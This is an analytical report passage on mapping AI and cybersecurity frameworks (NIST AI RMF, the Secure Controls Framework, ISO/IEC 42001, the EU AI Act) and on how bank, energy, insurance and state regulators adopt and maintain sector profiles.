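The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) uses the five relations to map every category and subcategory of NIST's AI framework to entries in the control catalogue described earlier.

The mapping begins with Govern 1.0, which heads the first group of outcomes and states generally that an organization's policies and practices for handling AI risks should be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". The mappers marked this as a subset of one catalogue entry, AAT-01, on AI governance, and as only intersecting with two others, on publishing security policies and on writing operating procedures. The subset label is easy to accept because AAT-01 repeats nearly all of NIST's wording and extends it to other autonomous technologies. For the same reason, a company that turned from Govern 1.0 to AAT-01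 would learn almost nothing about what to do.

The mapping has 309 rows: 239 (77 percent) are "intersects with", 46 are "equal" and 24 are "subset of". So many partial overlaps make set relations a poor fit for these two documents, according to NIST's advice. No row records a gap, although the publisher, the Secure Controls Framework, records gaps elsewhere. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2, Revision 1* (2026), which covers NIST's guidance on resilient systems, has rows marked "No applicable SCF control".

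Some of the labels are hard to defend. The mappers marked Measure 1.1 and Measure 1.2 as both equal to GOV-05, an entry that requires performance measures for a security and compliance program and doesn't mention AI. Measure 1.1 is about choosing metrics for the most significant AI risks, and Measure 1.2 is about checking whether those metrics are still appropriate. A company could satisfy GOV-05 by counting its unpatched servers every month, without achieving either Measure outcome.

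The label on Manage 2.4, the outcome on switching off AI systems that don't work as intended, matters more for deployed practice. NIST calls for shutdown mechanisms that are "in place and applied". The supposedly equal catalogue entry discussed earlier covers only criteria and a responsible person. A hospital could settle both on paper without having any way to disable its sepsis model.

Other labels understate the match. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring an AI system's functionality and behavior in production, and the catalogue's entry AAT-16 covers this in nearly identical words, yet the mappers marked the two as only intersecting. They also gave each row a strength score from 3 to 10, but Keller and colleagues describe such scores as subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for setting them. The Secure Controls Framework advertises that human experts made its mappings, whereas competitors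 use language-processing software. If experts did make them, the mislabeling may simply reflect how hard it is for careful readers to apply five labels consistently across 309 rows.

### How partial matches change a coverage percentage

A vendor or compliance manager can reduce a crosswalk to a single percentage, the share of one document that the other covers. The percentage depends heavily on how they count partial matches. Here are four ways of counting the 72 subcategories in the Secure Controls Framework's mapping.

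| What counts as covered | Subcategories covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "equal" row | 33 | 46% |
| At least one "equal" or "subset of" row | 47 | 65% |
| As above, with half credit for the other 25 | 59.5 | 83% |
| Any match | 72 | 100% |

All four figures come from the same table. The second is the right one for a claim of full coverage, if the labels are correct. The half credit in the third is arbitrary, because "intersects with" does not specify how much of an outcome the catalogue covers. A vendor could truthfully advertise the fourth figure only as meaning that every outcome is related to some entry.

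Classification errors can cancel out even in the second figure. If we reclassified Measure 1.1, Measure 1.2 and Manage 2.4 as partial matches and Measure 2.4 as a full one, coverage would fall only from 65 to about 63 percent. But Manage 2.4, the outcome on shutting systems down, would move from covered to uncovered, which should matter far more to a hospital than the two-point drop.

Two catalogues can have the same mapping totals but meet different outcomes. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, mapped the same 72 subcategories to the AI Adoption Controls Framework and found that its controls met 47 directly and 25 partly. The other mapping has the same totals, but the two disagree on six of the first ten outcomes. For example, Saxton found a direct match for the inventory of AI systems and a partial match for periodic review of risk management, while the other mapping rates the inventory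 as partial and the review as direct. Because the catalogues differ, this comparison doesn't test whether two mappers would agree. But a buyer who saw only that each product directly met 65 percent of the subcategories would wrongly conclude that they had the same gaps.

Saxton's notes are more useful than the total. On periodic review, Saxton writes that the catalogue includes audits but lacks planned monitoring between them, with defined roles. Someone could write a control from that note. The notes also show why no coverage percentage describes what an organization has put in place. The 47 direct matches hold only if the organization has reached Level 3 on the catalogue's own scale, yet one that has bought the catalogue and done nothing would get the same 65 percent.

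### Why chained crosswalks can claim false coverage

Comparing every pair among ten documents takes 45 crosswalks, but mapping each document to one central catalogue takes ten. Software can then connect any two documents through the catalogue. This saving makes chaining attractive, where a user infers that A relates to C because A relates to B and B relates to C.

The inference works for subsets. If A = {a}, B = {a, b} and C = {a, b, c}, then A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, so A is a subset of C. An organization that does everything in C also does everything in A.

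If set A intersects B and B intersects C, A and C may still not intersect. For example, let A = {a, b, c}, B = {c, d, e} and C = {e, f}. A and B share c, and B and C share e, but A and C share nothing.

Suppose A is a rule on hospital AI that requires a tested shutdown, trained staff and a named owner for each system. B is a general control on equipment, which requires a named owner, an inventory and secure disposal. C is a standard on destroying data, which requires secure disposal and a certificate of destruction. Software that follows the links from C through B to A will connect destroying old disks with overseeing AI. If it treats every link as a match, a hospital that fully meets C will appear to have 100 percent coverage of A, although meeting C satisfies none of A's three requirements.

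Other combinations give mixed results:

| A to B | B to C | What follows about A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as B does |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Subset | They share at least the content of B |
| Intersects | Subset | They share something |
| Subset | Intersects | Nothing |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

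The combination of subset and superset, which arises when two narrow outcomes both fit inside one broad control, is easy to get wrong. In the Secure Controls Framework's mapping, the outcomes on human oversight (Map 3.5) and on feedback from people involved with an AI system (Map 5.2) are both subsets of AAT-01. An organization that implements all of AAT-01 should satisfy both outcomes, but evidence that it meets one is not evidence that it meets the other.

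Chaining can also expose mistakes. The mappers marked both Measure 2.2, on protecting people who take part in evaluations, and Measure 3.1, on tracking new and existing AI risks, as equal to the entry AAT-17. If both labels were right, the two outcomes would be equal to each other. They clearly aren't, so at least one label is wrong. Publishers could run this check automatically.

In the documentation for NIST's tool that chains mappings between documents, Keller and colleagues explain that implementing an item in one document does not necessarily mean implementing the linked item in another, even where the relation is "equal". They want analysts to use the links as places to start reading. For example, a requirement in NIST's standard for contractors leads through an entry in the Special Publication 800-53 catalogue to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. The analyst can begin with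 those four instead of all 106.

Commercial tools can make a chain of mappings look more exact than it is. STIG Viewer, a website for looking up military security rules, connects the Secure Controls Framework to a rule on testing how systems start up and shut down. It does so through three mappings, two labeled "related" and one "equivalent", and scores the result 0.50. The score may be a reasonable discount for uncertainty, but a user could easily read it to mean that an organization is halfway to meeting the rule, which a number calculated from labels like "related" cannot establish.

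### Same words, different force

Crosswalks among NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act raise a problem besides overlap in content, because the three documents differ in what they can require and of whom. The AI Act is a law, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and accredited bodies certify organizations that meet them.

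*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* finds that the three frameworks match well in five areas. All three treat oversight as continuing throughout an AI system's life, make risk management the central activity, require transparency and documentation, call for human oversight, and address suppliers. A company can therefore reuse much of its evidence, such as test results and incident records, across them.

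Human oversight shows what a row in such a crosswalk can leave out.

| | NIST AI framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but needed for certification | Binding law |
| Main subject | Risk management activities | The organization's management system | Individual AI systems and the firms that supply or use them |
| On human oversight | Define, assess and document the processes | Apply the standard's oversight controls | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
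| Possible consequence of failure | None from NIST | No certificate | Fines and other enforcement |

One of the paper's worked examples is software that decides which scans a radiologist should read first. A record showing that the radiologist remains the decision-maker could count under all three documents. But a certificate for the developer's management system would not show that this product lets the radiologist overrule it. The paper calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". European harmonized standards could eventually provide a formal link to legal compliance, since following one would give a company a legal presumption of conformity. A private crosswalk cannot create that presumption, even if the wording of the documents matches closely.

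The documents can also give the same system different risk ratings. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank's credit model is high-risk under the Act even if the bank rates the model's remaining risk as low. A crosswalk that paired the two risk assessments might tempt the bank to use the lower rating for both. The paper sensibly recommends recording each rating separately.

A crosswalk that matches NIST outcomes to legal obligations does not show whether those obligations are in force. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk obligations until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A row that matches a NIST outcome to one of these obligations would look the same before and after the obligation took effect.

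These points rest on the texts of the three documents, so the paper's lack of field data does little to weaken them. That gap matters more for the paper's practical claim that organizations can run one library of controls for all three "without duplicative effort". The paper does not test this claim, and leaves measuring any reduction in duplicated controls and evidence to future work.

### What crosswalks save and what they cost

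Crosswalks could still reduce paperwork by letting one record serve several reviewers. The banks' cybersecurity profile goes further by merging several regulators' rules into one list. This reduces paperwork only if the reviewers accept the shared record, which a crosswalk cannot guarantee.

Crosswalks can also expose gaps, which is the most direct way they can improve practice. NIST suggests that an organization compare the documents it already follows with one it is thinking of adopting, to find what it would need to add. A manager who counts every partial match as full will miss these gaps. Mapping may also reveal faults in the documents themselves. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to report ambiguous wording and duplication, because this can improve the next edition.

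A looser crosswalk lets an organization relabel its existing controls as AI controls. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping links the outcome on phasing out AI systems safely (Govern 1.7) to an entry on disposing of equipment so that nobody can recover the data. A hospital has probably done that with old computers for years. It could add an AI label to the procedure and report progress, with no plan for what its doctors would do if it withdrew the sepsis model. Reusing a control is legitimate when the organization extends it to cover something it didn't cover before, for example by adding a model's files to its regular access reviews.

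The work can also take a lot of staff time. Nobody compares every possible pair of entries. With 72 outcomes and a catalogue of 1,534 entries, that would mean about 110,000 pairs and, at one minute each, more than 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships. Organizations can also use published tables, such as those the Secure Controls Framework sells as spreadsheets, but they still have to check the rows they rely on and repeat some of the work when a revision breaks the references.

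Keller and colleagues say the main reason for NIST's chaining tool is to reduce duplicated effort and inconsistent judgments, but they don't estimate how many hours it saves or how often mappers disagree. Both would be fairly easy to measure. Two teams could map the same documents independently and log their time, and an auditor could then record how much evidence the organization reused.

A study of agreement would have to allow for chance. If two people assigned labels at random in the proportions found in the Secure Controls Framework's mapping, they would agree on about 63 percent of the rows, because most rows would be labeled "intersects with" in both versions. An 80 percent agreement rate would therefore be less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement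 and 0 is no better than chance.

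## How regulators use profiles

A crosswalk lets a bank reuse one record for several regulators only if those regulators agree to accept it. Their agreement could also give banks more reason to follow a voluntary profile. A bank can ignore an industry group's spreadsheet without penalty, but it can face formal criticism, restrictions or fines if it fails to satisfy its examiners. Regulators' use of profiles and frameworks ranges from a sentence in a letter to binding law. Greater legal force does not reliably mean that anyone checks the controls more closely.

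### Forms of uptake in order of legal force

| Form of uptake | Example | What a firm must produce | Who checks operating controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in guidance | Bank regulators' list of cybersecurity resources | Nothing | Nobody |
| Acceptance in examinations | A bank's answers to its industry's cybersecurity profile | Answers and supporting records | Examiners, as far as they choose to test |
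| Safe harbor | Texas's AI law | Proof that it followed a named document, once accused | The attorney general or a court, if the firm raises the defense |
| Condition of a contract | Cyber Essentials for some British government contracts | A certificate | An assessor at the higher level; at the lower level, someone who reviews a questionnaire |
| Binding rule | Power-grid security standards | Records for each requirement | Auditors |

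A contract is more binding than guidance, but the buyer may never check more than the paperwork. GAO reported that the Defense Department did not consistently track whether contractors followed the security standard in their contracts. The department began phasing in assessments in November 2025, starting mostly with self-assessments by contractors. A bank examiner, by contrast, can ask to see last quarter's restoration log even when working from a document with no legal force.

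In the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Schroeder (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding like a rule.

None of the three stronger examples in the table involves a sector profile. Cyber Essentials is a general scheme, the Texas law refers to a technology profile, and the power-grid standards are themselves regulations. Sector profiles have mostly remained in the top two rows, where the banks' cybersecurity profile is the best case to study.

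### How the banks condensed 2,500 expectations

Large banks answer to several regulators, and each had its own questions about cybersecurity. According to DTCC, a company that processes securities trades, security chiefs at financial institutions reported in an industry survey that they spent up to 40 percent of their time on regulators' compliance requests. That is the top of a range, so the typical share may have been much lower. Banks and trade associations responded by writing a common assessment through the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which released it in 2018. A coalition of more than 30 firms and associations then formed the Cyber Risk Institute, which now maintains it as the CRI Profile.

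The drafters merged overlapping demands from many regulators into "diagnostic statements", which a bank answers and supports with evidence. They arranged these under functions based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. According to slides published by CEMLA (2019), an association of Latin American and Caribbean central banks, the drafters reduced more than 2,300 regulatory provisions to 277 statements. A later edition covers over 2,500 requirements with 318 statements, according to Anders' *Consider These FFIEC CAT Alternatives as August Sunset Nears*. In both editions, each statement replaces about eight provisions on average.

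American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reproduces one of them, GV.RM-01.01, which requires a bank's board or one of its committees to approve the bank's strategies and frameworks for managing technology and cybersecurity risk. These must also be part of the bank's business strategy and wider risk management. A bank that can truthfully answer yes can use that answer for several agencies' rules on board oversight.

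The statement does fairly well on the control test from the first section. It specifies an actor, the board or a committee, which none of the ten AI objectives in the lawyers' sample does. It also specifies an action, and a failure would show in board minutes that record no approval. But it sets no frequency, so a board that approved a strategy in 2019 and never revisited it could arguably still answer yes. The evidence also consists entirely of documents, which is natural for board oversight. Statements about protecting systems or detecting attacks should cover more of daily operations. Anders adds that the assessment tool includes guidance on responses and examples of evidence.

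Merging provisions saves work only where they require the same thing. Suppose one regulator requires the board to approve the strategy every year and another requires approval after any major change. If the merged statement keeps both conditions, the bank still has two things to do, and if it drops one, answering yes no longer satisfies both regulators. The 88 percent figure counts items on a list, so it does not measure hours saved.

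### Scaling by the damage to others

A bank first answers nine questions that place it in one of four tiers. Tier 1 is for institutions whose failure would have national or international effects, and Tier 4 is for those that answer no to every question for the higher tiers. Banks in lower tiers answer fewer statements. At the launch, the coordinating council expected the simplest institutions to have 73 percent fewer assessment questions and the most complex to have 49 percent fewer, according to Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0*. The baseline is apparently another assessment tool rather than the underlying regulations, since Palo Alto Networks' *Why Financial Institutions Are Adopting the CRI Profile* makes a similar comparison for the largest firms.

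The tiers are based on how much damage a bank's failure would do to others, whereas the Manufacturing Profile relies partly on the company's own lost revenue, and the financial sector's AI framework on how heavily the firm uses AI. Damage to others is a sensible basis for scaling safeguards because a bank already has a reason to protect itself from its own losses, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly benefit other banks and their customers.

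### The regulators retire their own tool

In June 2015, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state bank regulators coordinate, published the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT). Banks could use it to rate their inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) and the maturity of their defenses. The CAT was voluntary, but Carlson (2025), in *The nine lives of the FFIEC cyber assessment tool*, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and reports that banks relied on the tool for a decade.

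FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* announced that regulators would withdraw the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool on August 31, 2025. According to the OCC, they had decided not to update it for newer government resources, though they still considered its basic security controls sound. The regulators referred banks to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and to a set of performance goals from the government's cybersecurity agency. They added that banks "may also consider" two industry resources, the CRI Profile and the Center for Internet Security's controls, as quoted in the Center's *FFIEC CAT Sunset*.

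This was a mild endorsement at most. According to RegAlert's *SR 24-7* (2024), a summary of the Fed's letter on the change, the Federal Reserve does not endorse any particular self-assessment tool and continues to tailor its examinations to each institution's risks. The regulators did help banks learn about the Profile. FFIEC's *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition* (2025), a webinar held less than three weeks before the withdrawal, was about version 2.1 of the Profile.

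American Banker describes the Profile's benefit as letting a bank assess compliance once and report it to multiple regulators. The Fed's position limits that benefit, because a bank can bring its Profile answers to an examination but the examiner can still ask about anything else. This is probably good for the quality of controls, since an examiner who had to accept a bank's "yes" answer could not find out that its backups fail.

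### How many banks use the Profile

Published counts of the Profile's users differ by a factor of at least 40. American Banker reported in December 2025 that nearly 50 financial institutions used the Profile. The Cyber Risk Institute's president, Josh Magri, told Carlson that the institute had nearly 100 members. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's network for sharing threat information, published an undated interview summary with the claim that "Thousands of firms are using it" in the United States, Europe, Japan and Africa.

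Anyone can use the Profile without joining the institute, because it is a free spreadsheet, so a count of members can miss most users. The count can also include organizations that support the project without answering any of the Profile's statements. The institute's members at its founding included trade associations, which have no bank systems to assess.

The United States had about 4,400 federally insured banks in 2025. The "nearly 50" users would be about 1 percent of these banks if all of them were insured American banks. "Thousands" of users would be about 45 percent if the word meant 2,000 and all were such banks. Neither group is likely to consist only of American banks, since the Profile also has foreign users and users that are not banks. Treasury counts 800,000 organizations in the financial sector, and even 5,000 users would be about 0.6 percent of them.

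Large banks hold most of the industry's assets, so fifty institutions could cover a large share of the system's accounts and payments if they included most of the biggest banks. But none of these figures comes with a list of users, and "use" could mean anything from downloading the spreadsheet to running a security program with it.

### Whether examiners' acceptance drove adoption

Regulators' acceptance of the Profile was at least part of its appeal. Julie Rohlena of U.S. Bank told Carlson that the regulators' support strengthened the Profile's credibility and its long-term prospects. But she called the CAT's inadequacies "a primary driver" and said alignment with NIST's framework was also key. She mentioned the regulators' support last, after the Profile's regular updates and its way of measuring maturity. Carlson works for the American Bankers Association, which helped develop the Profile,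 so the article is unlikely to feature banks that rejected it.

Rohlena's account suggests that the regulators may have raised adoption more by withdrawing the CAT than by approving of its replacement. Banks that had used the CAT needed something else by the end of August 2025. The regulators had already listed the Profile as an option in 2019, when the CAT was still available, so user counts from before and after the withdrawal could help separate the two effects. Nobody appears to have published such counts, or figures on how many former CAT users chose each of the four resources.

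Some banks may also have lost a useful tool in the change. Trey Maust, the executive chairman of Lewis and Clark Bank, called the CAT "unparalleled" at measuring inherent risk and told Carlson that the industry still needs an equivalent. He also credited it with improving awareness and governance at every bank that deployed it. This is one banker's opinion, but it concerns a tool that regulators issued themselves, which is strong backing for a voluntary assessment.

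### A voluntary energy profile beside binding rules

Electricity companies work under a much stricter arrangement. On December 1, 2026, the Department of Energy published its Energy Sector Cloud Cybersecurity Profile for companies considering running operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, on outside cloud services. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a guide by the power-security consultant Patrick Miller, describes the 244-page profile in detail.

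For every outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, the profile describes the risks that cloud services can add and gives example controls. It divides the controls between the company and its cloud provider, with 56 separate lists for the provider. The profile isn't legally binding, but a utility could make items from those lists binding by putting them in a purchase contract. The profile also guides companies through evaluating, planning, implementing and maintaining a cloud service. The evaluation ends in a formal decision on whether to go ahead, and "no change" is an acceptable result.

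The department states in a disclaimer that the profile is not part of any regulatory framework and is not meant for regulatory use. It offers free help with self-evaluation to electricity, oil and gas companies that ask for it, so a company that never asks is not checked. By contrast, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's critical infrastructure standards are mandatory for the companies they cover, and auditors check compliance. The study of flaws in security standards included one of these standards.

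The profile's main text mentions those standards only once, where it advises companies to match their internal incident categories to the mandatory requirements and deadlines for reporting security incidents. Because it says so little about these binding rules, a company could follow all 244 pages and still break them. For example, a department official said in 2024 that regulations often prohibit large traditional fossil-fuel plants from using the cloud, according to Federal News Network's *Energy working with renewables industry, cloud providers on cyber requirements*.

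The department had good reasons to keep the profile separate from the reliability standards. It does not write those standards, and companies and cloud providers might have shared less of their experience if they had expected auditors to use the profile against them. Miller considers the profile more thorough than anything else he has seen from the department on this subject and expects companies to use it. But its influence will depend on their interest, whereas the binding rules affect even reluctant companies.

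Those rules already apply to some deployed AI. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that federal audits of compliance with the grid standards raised AI tools' access as an issue under CIP-004-7, a standard on personnel and access. The auditors did not need an AI profile to do this, because a rule about who can access sensitive systems also applies when a company connects an AI tool to them.

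### What bank supervisors use for AI

As of early December 2026, no American bank supervisor appears to have adopted the financial sector's AI framework as an examination standard. Illinois Lawyer Now reports that federal and state regulators worked on it, but their involvement does not commit any agency to examining banks against it.

The consultancy Sia Partners (2026) goes further, calling both this framework and NIST's AI framework "de facto standards". It argues that they are following the path of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which it says began as voluntary guidance and became an examination benchmark. But Treasury officials told GAO in 2018, four years after the cybersecurity framework appeared, that bank regulators were not asking about it in examinations. The Fed's refusal to endorse a tool also shows that regulators can recommend a framework without turning it into a benchmark.

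The agencies have instead issued their own guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. Several practices in it come close to controls. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, compare its results with what later happened, and have it challenged by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed.

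Two limits reduce the guidance's importance for AI. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They also exclude generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", but keep other AI models in scope. If a bank uses a conventional credit-scoring model and a language-model chatbot, the guidance covers the scoring model and leaves the chatbot to the bank's general risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so many smaller banks fall largely outside it, whatever models they use. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including the excluded types.

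The OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed part of this gap on November 4, 2026, with its framework for examiners. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. Its sixteen components cover subjects such as permitted uses, human oversight, testing and suppliers. The executive summary connects the framework to the model risk guidance but does not mention NIST's AI framework or the financial sector's.

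The OCC's approach improves on the financial sector's framework in one respect. It assesses each use of AI by the harm a failure could cause, whereas the framework assigns the whole bank a single stage. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Some of the OCC's material also covers whether controls work. For riskier uses, a bank may test how it would detect a failure, contain it and suspend the system, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). People who monitor an AI system should have the "practical ability to intervene" as well as the authority. An examiner could check this by asking the person on duty to show how to stop the system, which would be better evidence than a written policy.

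It is uncertain whether examiners will do so. The OCC suggests what a bank "may" do and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. If Schroeder is right about how banks respond to such guidance, many will prepare for these questions anyway. The sector framework could supply them with example controls and evidence. But a bank with limited staff might reasonably start with its own supervisor's document and leave the 230 control objectives for later.

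Sector profiles might also affect practice through state regulators. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that these regulators look to guidance like the sector framework even when federal oversight is less aggressive. That is plausible, but it concerns how regulators might form expectations, and no state appears to require the framework.

### Legal protection in Colorado and Texas

State legislators have tried to reward the use of AI frameworks more directly. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given companies a defense if they discovered and corrected a violation while following NIST's AI framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. No company used the defense, so Colorado provides no evidence on whether legal protection changes practice.

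Texas has a similar defense. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits certain AI systems, such as those intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing, user feedback and an internal review. To rely on an internal review, it must substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized AI risk management framework.

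The Texas legislature wrote a profile into law, though that profile covers a technology, not a sector. The financial sector's AI framework might qualify as another recognized framework, but no court appears to have ruled on this. It is also unclear what substantial compliance means for a profile with more than 200 suggested actions, many of which have no deadline or measure of success.

The defense could improve practice because it requires a company to find the violation itself. A completed crosswalk would not be enough if nobody had reviewed the AI system. But a company can also qualify through testing or feedback without following any framework, so the defense is only a weak reason to adopt one. The act's central prohibitions also depend on intent, so a hospital that carelessly runs a faulty sepsis model has probably not violated them and would not need the defense.

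Under safe harbors generally, nobody examines a company's evidence until something has gone wrong. Congress partly addressed this timing problem for health care in a 2021 cybersecurity law. When the health department decides on fines or the length of an audit, it must consider whether an organization had recognized security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include NIST's practices and a set written for health care. A hospital cannot get credit for adopting a framework the week after a breach, and a full year of records is harder to fake than a policy document. A legislature could add the same condition to an AI safe harbor.

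### Insurance commissioners ask for records

Insurance regulators have connected NIST's AI framework to supervision more closely than the bank agencies have. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. A model bulletin has no effect until a state issues its own version, and roughly half the states had done so by the end of 2025.

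Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written program for the responsible use of AI. They may, but need not, base all or part of it on a framework from a standards organization. The commissioners give NIST's AI framework as an example. The obligations come from existing insurance laws, such as those against unfair discrimination, and the bulletin explains how regulators expect insurers to meet them when they use AI.

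The bulletin also describes what a regulator may request in an investigation or examination, such as the written program, information about particular models and the data behind them, supplier contracts, and records of validation and testing, including checks for drift. An insurer that had only mapped its policies to NIST's outcomes would have few validation and testing records to show. But regulators may never request the records, and a test report does not prove that anyone changed the model after a bad result.

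The commissioners achieved this with the general framework. They did not need a separate AI profile for insurers, because the bulletin itself connected the framework to insurance law and provided the list of evidence. This complicates the argument for tailoring. A regulator that wants better controls may gain more by listing the records it will inspect than by waiting for the industry to rewrite 72 outcomes.

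### Real consequences or better paperwork

Supporters of regulators using profiles argue that it corrects the main weakness of a voluntary profile, which is that firms can ignore it without consequence. Once examiners recognize a profile, a security manager can tell the board that a missing safeguard may cause trouble at the next examination, which makes it easier to get money for the safeguard. A common list also lets an agency compare banks and see which problems are widespread.

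Sceptics reply that banks will learn to produce whatever satisfies examiners. Praise for the CRI Profile gives them some support, because it is largely about compliance. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products to banks, reports that one institution cut the effort of its regulatory examinations by an average of 35 percent after adopting the Profile. It attributes the savings from such assessments partly to fewer interviews with the bank's own experts, who are the people most likely to know when a documented control is not used in practice.

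The time saved could still be valuable. If a security chief spent 40 percent of a 40-hour week on compliance and the Profile cut all of that work by 35 percent, it would free 5.6 hours a week. This estimate is generous because it combines the top of a survey's range with one institution's anecdote. The institution might spend the hours fixing vulnerabilities, or it might employ fewer people.

Both sides could be right about different examinations, depending on whether the examiner asks for live demonstrations or only collects the spreadsheet. The agencies' public documents leave this choice mostly to the examiner, so whether a profile improves a bank's controls or only its paperwork may depend on who examines it.

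Outsiders cannot easily find out which happens more often, because American bank examination reports are confidential, but the regulators could. They know what problems examiners found at each bank before and after August 2025, when all users of the CAT lost it at once. They could ask each bank which replacement it chose and compare how often the same security problems came back under each one. Banks that chose the CRI Profile may have been better run to begin with, but the earlier examination reports would show much of that difference.

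## How profiles are maintained and how they go out of date

Bank regulators withdrew their own cybersecurity assessment tool in 2025 after deciding not to update it. Any profile can be withdrawn, or stay in use after parts of it have become wrong, so the argument for tailoring needs a fourth premise, that the profile stays current. In cybersecurity, the banks' profile matched a new version of NIST's framework within days, while manufacturers were still waiting for a final version of theirs almost three years later. In the financial sector's AI framework, one reference went out of date after 57 days.

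### What a profile depends on

A profile can become wrong when its parent framework changes, when the laws and standards it relies on change, or when its assumptions about technology no longer hold.

A new version of the parent framework can change the codes for its outcomes. The Cybersecurity Framework's outcome on backups was PR.IP-4 in version 1.1 and is PR.DS-11 in version 2.0. A plant that uses the 2020 edition of the Manufacturing Profile still gets sound advice on backups, but a supplier who looks up the old code in the current framework won't find it. New content in the parent framework causes more trouble than new codes. For the 2025 draft of the profile, Stouffer and colleagues added guidance for the new Govern function and for categories on supply chains, platform security and resilient infrastructure, so a plant with the older edition has less guidance in those areas. The total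 number of outcomes fell only from 108 to 106, so the count understates the size of the revision.

Profiles also refer to laws, standards and tools that other bodies control. ABA Banking Journal (2021) reported that version 1.2 of the banks' profile included a mapping to the regulators' assessment tool. After the regulators withdrew the tool, the mapping was useful mainly to banks that wanted to transfer their old answers to the profile.

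Changes in technology are the hardest to notice because nobody announces that a piece of guidance no longer fits. Suppose a profile for banks asks staff to review an AI system's output before anyone uses it. That works for a tool that drafts letters. If a bank later replaces the tool with an agent that makes payments, the money may be gone before staff have anything to review, even though the profile, the framework and the law haven't changed.

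The draft *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0: A Guide to Creating Community Profiles* (Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone, 2024) lists many events that might call for updating a profile, including new threats, laws, contracts, insurance terms and versions of the parent framework. It leaves each community to decide how often to review its profile and when to retire it. It also suggests measuring the profile's impact as each community sees fit. NIST published the draft on the same day as version 2.0 of the framework and closed the comment period in May 2024. In June 2026 the guide's web page still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

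### Months behind the parent framework

NIST released version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework on February 26, 2024. Five profiles that existed before then show how differently their owners responded.

| Profile | First issued | First edition for version 2.0 | Months after February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | October 2018 | February 2024 | 0 |
| Ransomware | February 2022 | Draft, January 2025 | About 11 to the draft |
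| Manufacturing | 2017 | Draft, September 2025 | 19 to the draft |
| Satellite networks | September 2023 | None by late April 2024 | About 2 or more |
| Fast charging of electric vehicles | October 2023 | None by late April 2024 | About 2 or more |

The last two rows give minimums because they come from a list in NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Community Profiles* (2024), a webinar held eight weeks after NIST released version 2.0. Four of the six profiles on that list still used version 1.1. NIST issued the satellite and charging profiles less than six months before version 2.0 came out, when it was already drafting the new version.

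The Manufacturing Profile has the longest record. Stouffer, Zimmerman and colleagues wrote the original, *Cybersecurity framework manufacturing profile* (2017), for the 2014 framework. NIST updated the framework in April 2018, and the matching edition, Stouffer, Zimmerman and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1 Manufacturing Profile*, came out 30 months later, in October 2020. NIST released version 2.0 of the framework in February 2024. Comments on the draft profile for that version closed in November 2025, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. If so, the current delay is already longer than the previous one, and the final published profile has matched the current framework for about 40 of the 104 months since April 2018.

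Most of the advice stayed usable during the other 64 months, since a rule about restoring backups still applies when its code changes. But a manufacturer had no easy way to tell which parts were out of date.

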